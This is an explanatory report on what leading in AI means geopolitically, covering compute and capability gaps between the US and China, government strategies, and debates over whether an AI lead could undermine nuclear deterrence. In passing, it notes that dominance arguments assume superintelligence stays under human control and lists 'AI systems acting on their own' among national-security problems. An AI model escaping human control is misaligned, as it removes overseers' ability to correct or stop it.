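# Leading in AI: Geopolitical Advantage, Intelligence Agencies and the Role of Government

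## What does it mean to lead in AI, and why do governments care?

A country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) when it has an advantage over other countries in building, powering or using AI systems. In official statements since 2017, leaders in China, Russia and the United States have described such leadership as a source of national power. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, so most of the debate is about them. Intelligence agencies use the most capable systems in their own work and try to find out how advanced other countries' systems are.

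### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, translate a telegram and plan an experiment, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job, such as recognising faces. New models come out so often that one at the frontier in spring may no longer be there by winter. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) counted about eighteen new frontier models during the eight months its commission sat, roughly one every two weeks.

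Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it vast amounts of text, code and images and adjust the numbers until it predicts the material well. Then they train it further on tasks that people or other programs can grade, which enables it to carry out long jobs as well as predict text.

All of this takes compute, the computing power needed to train AI models and run them for users. Compute comes from specialised chips, many thousands of them wired together in a data centre. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The chips in turn need electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers from Georgetown University, the research institute Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that if the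 largest installations keep growing on trend, the leading machine of 2030 will hold two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

Data comes largely from the public internet, licensed collections and material that developers generate with older models. It can also come from a competitor through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. This is much cheaper than developing those abilities from scratch. Few people know how to do this work, and they move between countries. Stanford HAI found that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and most of that drop is recent.

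Money is the main reason companies, not states, build frontier models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. In 2021 a US national commission asked for $40 billion of federal money for AI research, which it called a modest down payment; the industry now spends that much in about two weeks. Companies can raise such sums because investors expect customers to pay for the models. The big internet firms also had a head start because they already owned data centres and employed many of the researchers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

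Chinese frontier developers are companies too, though they work with far less private capital. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude any investment by Chinese state bodies. So when people say that a country leads in AI, they usually mean that companies on its territory do, and its government may not be able to make use of that lead.

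### Three senses of leading

A country can lead in the capability of its models, in the compute it holds, or in how widely its people and institutions use AI. The rankings differ so much that saying a country "leads in AI" means almost nothing without specifying which measure.

Most people take leading in AI to mean having the most capable models. Evaluators measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, or by asking people to choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. A lead in capability is best expressed as the number of months a follower would need to match what the leader can do now. American companies hold the top places, with Chinese developers some months behind and nobody else close. The United States also produces more notable models. The Next Web reported a count of 50 for 2025, against 30 for China, though China's number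 had doubled in a year.

The American position is stronger in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 2025 supercomputer study found similar shares, 75% and 15%, using a list of individual machines. The gap is partly deliberate, since the United States maintains export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or access to them abroad. Smugglers get around these controls, which makes the Chinese figure less certain than the American one. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled through 2025.

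Ranking countries by how many of their people use AI gives a quite different order. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of its working-age population using AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United States, where most of the leading models come from, ranks 21st at 31.3%. China's figure is 16.4%, slightly below the world figure of 17.8%. These numbers deserve some caution because Microsoft worked mainly from computers running Windows and from its own products, as Arab News pointed out in *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, and it had no consolidated data for China, Russia or Iran. The measure also counts only individual users, so a country could rank high even if its factories and armed forces hardly used AI. China ranks low on it but leads the world in installing industrial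 robots.

Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from its inventors to the firms, agencies and armies that use it. They pay particular attention to the diffusion of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, can raise productivity in most parts of an economy. Many people think AI is one. If they are right, the country that invents the best models may not gain the most from them.

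Most countries have no prospect of leading in models or in compute. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argued that there are two contests. The United States and China compete to be first. Other countries can get AI that is good enough for most strategic purposes without building a frontier model, but they must decide whom to depend on for it. His argument relies on freely downloadable models continuing to catch up with the frontier within months, which he acknowledged may not last.

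### How governments came to treat AI as national power

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017. It described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and a strategic technology for the future, in the English text of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council acknowledged that China still lacked several things, including high-end chips, original theory and top talent. It left technical choices mainly to companies and kept planning, support and regulation for the state.

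The Chinese leadership's current goals for AI are open to interpretation. American discussion often focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a powerful tool. If Chan is right, Beijing could be content with a position that Washington would regard as losing.

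Vladimir Putin supplied the best-known wording six weeks after the Chinese plan came out, in a televised lesson for schoolchildren on 1 September 2017. According to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he opened by telling the pupils that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. The Associated Press spread his remark about AI worldwide in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017). Less famously, he also said that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. Taken together, his remarks sound more like the worry of a country that does not expect to come first than a plan to dominate others.

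In the United States, the fullest early statement came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They worried that most of the world's best chips came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water, and they wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. The commission's members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, companies that stood to gain from the spending it recommended. In its *Final Report*, the commission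 rejected the popular comparison between the contest over AI and the race to the moon.

Four years later the Trump administration revived the comparison with the moon race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), said that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the one in space. Trump's preamble, quoted by Harvard Kennedy School, described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. The administration wanted to lead in every sense at once. In the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, it called for the most powerful systems, far more energy and chip production, and leadership in applying AI, arguing that growth comes from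 a technology's uses. It also wanted allies to build on American technology, but Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned that talk of dominance may put off foreign governments already uneasy about relying on American cloud companies.

The most recent such statement is a memorandum on AI in national security, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and tells agencies to get the best frontier models from industry without delay.

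Officials have described leadership in AI more ambitiously over these nine years, but their reasoning has not developed as much. They name the rewards of leading (standards, growth, military strength) but mostly do not explain how a better model would produce them. They also say little about how long an advantage would have to last to be worth having.

### The agencies and the stages of their work

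The June 2026 memorandum applies to the armed forces and to the intelligence community, the 18 US organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. Four matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secret networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, carries out covert operations and analyses information of every kind. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces for American commanders and defence officials. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses satellite and aerial images to establish what is on the ground and what has changed. Britain's GCHQ is the counterpart of the NSA and also combines interception with defence. China's Ministry of State Security combines espionage abroad, including hacking, with counter-intelligence at home.

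Intelligence work passes through several stages. Suppose an agency suspects that a foreign navy is preparing a missile test. During collection, the agency gathers raw material. A satellite photographs the port, an antenna records radio traffic, and an officer meets a source who works in the dockyard. During processing, specialists make the material usable by decrypting, transcribing and translating the radio traffic and marking the ships in the photographs. During analysis, someone who knows that navy compares the evidence, considers which pieces might be mistaken or planted, and judges how likely a test is. During reporting, the analyst gives this judgement, with a statement of confidence, to the people who have to act on it. Textbooks usually add an earlier stage, in which policymakers say what they want to know.

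The stages of intelligence work strain an agency in different ways. Sensors can collect far more than linguists and image specialists will ever look at, so much of the material is processed late or never. In analysis, ambiguity and deception are bigger problems than volume, and reading faster does not necessarily lead to better judgments.

This raises three questions. Does a lead in AI give a country power over others, as the official statements assume, and would rivals let that lead last? How do intelligence agencies use frontier models, and how much do the models improve their work? Would AI advance faster if governments were more closely involved? The most extreme form of involvement would be a national project, which a government directs and largely pays for, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.

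## How would a lead in AI become power over other countries?

Researchers, investors and AI companies have tried to explain how a lead in AI would become power over other countries, which official statements mostly leave out. Some argue that the leading country could dominate every other country, while others expect a useful advantage, like the one a richer economy or a better air force already gives. People often treat evidence for such an advantage as evidence for dominance, although dominance requires much more to be true.

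### The argument for dominance

The present debate began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*). He had in mind a single AI project, or the machine itself, more than a country. He expected progress to accelerate sharply once an AI system contributed more to its own improvement than people did. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, he concluded that a head start of months might then be enough to stop every competitor.

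Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, questioned how much power a lead in AI would bring in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest share of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. He agreed that a very fast jump could be decisive, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A country starts with far more than a billion dollars, so it would need a much smaller multiple to gain a decisive advantage, but speed and surprise would matter just as much.

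Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Developers would then use this AI for AI research and have superintelligence roughly a year later. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers advancing military technology by a century in less than a decade.

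Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

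If research covers a century of progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of progress. But Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of months might be decisive. To turn three months into 20 years of progress, research would have to run 80 times faster than normal, not ten. He suggested that the first superintelligent systems might win by hacking, or with limited swarms of drones, before anyone had built a new generation of weapons. The Gulf War is a poor precedent for this, because the coalition had already built its guided bombs and stealth aircraft and trained people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

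Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University, so he now has a financial stake in rapid AI progress.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of this argument. It assumes that AI will take over AI research and that the leader's margin will become too large to close. The leader would then use its AI to develop new weapons and vastly increase production, and would shut down everyone else's AI programmes by force or the threat of force. The argument also assumes that people can keep a superintelligence under control. Many experts reject it because they expect AI to automate a great deal of work without producing any weapon that would let one country prevail over the rest.

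### New weapons and faster research

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on defence, gave US senators a more cautious version in March 2025. The first problem in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a hacking capability that could disable an enemy's computer forces before they could hit back. The second is a systemic shift in national power, which needs no single breakthrough. AI might make it easier to find things than to hide them, or favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, and countries that had prepared would gain. The other three are amateurs building dangerous weapons, AI systems acting on their own, and instability as countries race.

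A wonder weapon would most benefit whoever developed it first. Mitre thought that in a systemic shift, adopting the technology well would matter more than inventing it (discussed in a section below).

*AI and International Security*, by OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes three ways AI could affect power between countries. It could change which countries can use or deter force, which resources national power depends on, and how well governments understand their rivals. The researchers spoke to 18 senior people in security, science and economics, including a former secretary of the navy, a former national security adviser and OpenAI's chief economist. None expressed confidence that they could predict what AI would do.

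Submarines illustrate the first pathway. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a hundred years of progress at the old rate, reaching the level planners had expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In 2040 the last of the twelve would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected that boat to face at its retirement in about 2080.

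A lead in AI could help a country find its rival's submarines. Steel hulls disturb the earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting such disturbances, but at present they need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. If AI helped chemists find a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures, these sensors could detect even submarines designed to be as quiet as possible. The rival navy could change its tactics and some of its equipment, but it could not easily replace the steel hulls. At the assumed rate of progress, a country one year ahead in this research would have sensors ten years more advanced than its rival's.

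Pruet and colleagues used the tenfold rate as an illustration, not a forecast. They noted that Microsoft's chief executive hopes for the same acceleration in chemistry and materials science, with 250 years of progress in 25. They also cited the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Even if the optimists are right about research, finding submarines would still require manufacturing the sensors, spreading them over a large part of the ocean and testing them on real submarines. If AI speeds up the research tenfold but the construction only twofold, most of the wait will be for construction.

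### Hacking, growth and foresight

Hacking appears in almost every version of the argument because it doesn't require building ships or other military hardware. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. A state with sole access to such a model could find weaknesses in its rivals' networks faster than they could repair them. The advantage might not last, since defenders can also use AI to find and fix those weaknesses. This report later covers what models have actually achieved in hacking.

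A lead could also make a country richer. Aschenbrenner thought automated labour might raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes almost fourteen times larger in a decade, while one growing at 3% becomes about a third larger. If the two started out equal, the first would end up about ten times the size of the second.

That would be an enormous change, but it would not necessarily make other countries obey. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is already about fifteen times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Wealth has not been enough in either case to make a nuclear-armed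 government give way on something it cares about deeply. Growth would buy more weapons, more aid and more influence over countries without nuclear arms.

Better foresight is the least familiar of these routes. In many operations, a move looks good at first but turns out badly several steps later. Pruet and colleagues called this a trap and gave the reorganisation of military supplies as a classic case. If the damage becomes visible only at the eighth step, a planner who can look nine steps ahead can set a trap that a planner who reliably looks six steps ahead will not see. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a sudden difference once it lets a planner see far enough ahead to spot a common trap.

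AI might also make it harder for governments to keep secrets for long. Some of their secrets are about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan, and others are about nature, such as how a weapon works. A model might infer secrets about people from patterns of behaviour, and rediscover secrets about nature without any spying. GCHQ's mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication online, and kept it secret for years until others described it openly. A country with better models could make such discoveries sooner, inside a data centre where its rivals couldn't see them. OpenAI's researchers want people to study this possibility, but they offered little evidence of how large the effect would be.

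In the resource pathway, the advantage would come from compute. If more compute yields more research and better plans, a country with ten times as much as another might make discoveries decisively faster. But it might also have spent heavily on the wrong technology. Pruet and colleagues proposed that analysts measure how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its compute in an emergency. The speed of redirection matters because a country might own many chips and still be slow to turn them to military or intelligence work.

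### Dependence, rules and Anthropic's case for a longer lead

*2028*, a May 2026 policy paper by Claude developer Anthropic, divides the competition with China into four fronts: who builds the most capable models, who puts them to use at home, whose technology the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable while the economy changes. Anthropic considers model capability the most important, but accepts that a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead if it used them better and sold them more widely.

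In its paper, Anthropic asks Washington to help the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The government would do more to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and act against distillation. With that lead, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects governments to be able to field some new military capabilities within weeks, so a year or two would leave time to benefit from them. It also thinks a comfortable lead would ease the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly, and give democracies time to set rules.

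At Aschenbrenner's rate, this lead would equal 10 to 20 years of military research, rather less than the lead he thought the coalition had over Iraq. Anthropic, however, expects a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a finishing line.

Selling AI abroad gives a country power that does not depend on force. If banks, hospitals and ministries in other countries rely on American models, Washington can threaten to withhold them. The Spectator reported that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend non-US persons' access to Fable and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, after officials raised national security concerns. Whatever the officials intended, foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off.

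This leverage works best on friendly countries that have bought the most, and hardly at all on China, which has its own models. Using it also gives customers a reason to find another supplier. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute quoted, observed that Chinese models already have willing users overseas, partly because anyone can download them. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Beijing gains the influence instead, through cheap models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres across poorer countries.

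Anthropic also expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for it. Aschenbrenner offered nuclear policy as a precedent. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accepted limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. A leader can evidently trade access to its technology for agreement on rules. But the United States negotiated those limits together with the Soviet Union, long after losing its own monopoly on the bomb, so the precedent is little evidence of what a leader could impose alone.

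Both companies have a commercial interest in what they conclude about the value of a lead in AI, though their arguments may still be right. Anthropic is asking for measures that would hold back its Chinese competitors and for help selling American AI abroad. OpenAI sells its models to governments, and officials who believe that compute may decide national power have good reason to buy more of it.

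### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

To dominate a nuclear-armed country, the country leading in AI would have to escape retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works because enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. An attacker could try to destroy every weapon at once, cut the links between the state's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the state launched in response. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence would make this possible.

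In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the obstacles have been cost rather than physics. He expected military hardware to become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s if AI took over most of the design and engineering. The leader in AI could then afford projects that no country can afford now.

Submarines are the hardest target because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker might use AI to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that can detect a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites with lasers that reach down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow a submarine after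 detection.

Winter-Levy doubted that this would be enough. Underwater drones have little endurance, and an attacker would need a vast number of them, some in waters the defender controls. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. From roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Even then, it could not have counted on finding them all. Missing even one could be fatal, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

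Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI has a better chance of finding these, because it is already good at spotting known types of vehicle in large numbers of satellite images. It would not need to find a truck's exact location, because in most published models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where the truck might be with nuclear warheads. A smaller search area means fewer warheads. Lalwani listed some cheap countermeasures, including netting over roads, dummy trucks, and short moves at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further, arguing that AI may give more help to the side that deceives than to the side that searches, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

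Missile defence has less than half an hour to pick out warheads that travel among decoys at about twenty times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cited talk in Washington of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Pimpale replied that the outcome depends on relative costs. The defence loses if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but it would win if AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000.

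Pimpale's example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but he predicts a tenfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor cost as much as the missile, and defenders would also have to pay for the extra interceptors that decoys would use up. Even the tenfold figure looks optimistic on his own evidence. At the two rocket companies he examined, production and launch operations made up 31% to 51% of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and suppliers, where Pimpale does expect savings because testing and design account for much of the price of specialised parts.

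Attacks on command systems are the hardest to judge, because the systems are secret. The American system has more than 150 parts. Winter-Levy thought that hacking was the most likely way for AI to matter, even if it only delayed a response while other weapons struck. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, noted that the weapons themselves are old, simple and not connected to any network. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the captain to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles automatically if its command appeared to have been destroyed.

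An attacker would have to succeed at nearly all of this at the same moment, so small chances of failure add up. If it had a 95% chance of finding any given submarine, independently of the others, its chance of finding ten at once would be about 60%. It could not rehearse the attack, and it could not test its hacking tools on the real network without seeming to start a war. Lalwani wondered whether a president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, let alone act on it.

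Some strategists think even a partial success would be worth having. If AI let the United States destroy nine-tenths of an enemy's weapons, it might lose two cities instead of twenty, and its threats might become more believable. American policy has long favoured limiting damage in this way. Most academics who study the question reply that no sane government would accept losing two cities either. The two sides disagree about how much loss leaders would tolerate, so better technology would not settle the question.

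The sceptics acknowledge that a very fast advance in AI is the most serious difficulty for their view, which depends on the defender having time to respond. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors, but might not notice that the other side had suddenly become much better at analysing pictures it already had. Deterrence could also weaken before anyone could carry out a complete strike. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warned that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably find its submarines.

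### Dominance and a useful edge

Even if deterrence holds, a lead in AI could still give a country a large advantage. Goldstein and Salib expect that the first country with AGI would win more of the conflicts that nuclear powers fight through proxies or over distant territory. If that country were China, they argue, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own soil, but it probably could not make a credible nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The United States would remain independent but lose much of its ability to police the world.

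A lead in AI brings dominance only if several more conditions all hold. AI must speed up AI research so much that followers cannot catch up. Wang doubts this because Chinese developers are behind the Americans, but not by years. He expects the United States would lose a monopoly on superintelligence, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence proved decisive at once. The leader must also turn discoveries into working weapons before others copy or counter them, and those weapons must remove almost all of a rival's power to retaliate. Its government must be willing to use the weapons or threaten to. The United States did not launch a preemptive strike on the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. The AI must also remain under human control throughout.

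A useful edge requires only that better models do some valuable work sooner, that a government can obtain them and use them well, and that the lead lasts long enough for the purpose. The time needed depends on how the government uses the lead. A few weeks may be enough to break into a network before its owner repairs it. A new way of finding submarines could take years to build, so a lead of some months might end before the first sensors were deployed.

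## How large is the present lead, and would it grow or shrink?

On tests that developers cannot easily prepare for, the best Chinese models of 2026 have been about six to eight months behind the best public American ones. On some other measures, the gap is close to zero. Six to eight months is enough time for some hacking but not to build a new fleet of undersea sensors, so it matters a lot whether the gap is growing.

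### The gap in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies built every model that has held the top score since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures use scores through December 2025.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations, which treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. Fitting this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives each model a single ability score. The lag is the time since American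 models first reached DeepSeek's score.

DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months. The lag in hacking was four months, since GLM-5.2 matched a model from February.

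A month later Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and many people concluded that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

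Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than at coding. In a joint preliminary test by the British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known browser flaws to turn into working attacks. The strongest models could run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

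More recent estimates are similar. In November 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best at hacking of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder reported that the British institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. The gap may have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened again in the autumn, but these differences are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them.

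### Why the measures disagree

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The figure comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Many of their questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the ratings partly reflect style. The lead had fallen from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and Abiri (2025) used those figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue that leads in AI do not last. By this measure, the gap grew by one percentage point between February 2025 and March 2026, even though Stanford described it as effectively closed.

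Old benchmarks have a similar problem. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which leaves little room to measure a difference. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Averaging scores over many easy tests will therefore make a follower look close to the leader.

Developers also choose which results to publish. On the results DeepSeek selected, its model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found that it matched models about eight months old. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. A developer can get such results without cheating, by training on the kinds of problem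 that famous benchmarks contain. Its model will then do better on those problems than on unfamiliar work.

Two rankings from the autumn of 2026 show how much the choice of test and scoring method matters. On LiveBench, a public set of tests, a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 in September and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to Inc. Russia. In late November Artificial Analysis, which had just changed its methods, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. CAISI's approach deserves the most weight because the agency uses private tests, commits to them beforehand and expresses the gap as time, although it is part of the US government and so belongs to one of the two competitors.

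None of these figures covers models that companies have not released. CAISI's July table gives some idea of how much difference such models could make, because it included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. On the browser-flaw test, GLM-5.2 scored 21, the better of the two public American models scored 41, and Mythos Preview scored 57. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration was still debating how best to release two newer Anthropic models. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than the lead among public models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

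The compute gap is much wider than the capability gap. Epoch AI's estimates from customs records imply that the United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and Abiri cited a figure of ten times for the total in 2025. The gap between single training runs can be larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.1, released the same month, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. An advantage of that size has given the United States a lead of some months, so compute on its own looks like an inefficient way to stay ahead.

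### What a lead in months is worth

A lead of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster. One measure of capability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months has models that can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as its rival's can. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, puts the current doubling time at four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means tasks 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long.

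Suppose the leader's best model can do a job that takes a person 16 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. A follower seven months behind can do a job that takes just under five hours. A year later, the leader can do a 128-hour job and the follower a job of about 38 hours. The follower is still seven months behind and the ratio is still 3.4, but the difference has grown from 11 hours to 90. Analysts can therefore correctly describe the same lead as stable if they measure it in months or as a ratio, or as growing if they measure the difference in hours.

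The table gives the factor for several leads at the current doubling time, and at a slower one for comparison.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 23 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

At today's pace, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants for the United States would thus let American models complete tasks 8 to 64 times as long as their rivals could. This multiple measures task length, not power, and is based mostly on software work. A user with a weaker model can often split a long job into short ones, so the lead matters most where a job cannot be split, or where the weaker model fails at one essential step, as Kimi K3 did with the browser flaws.

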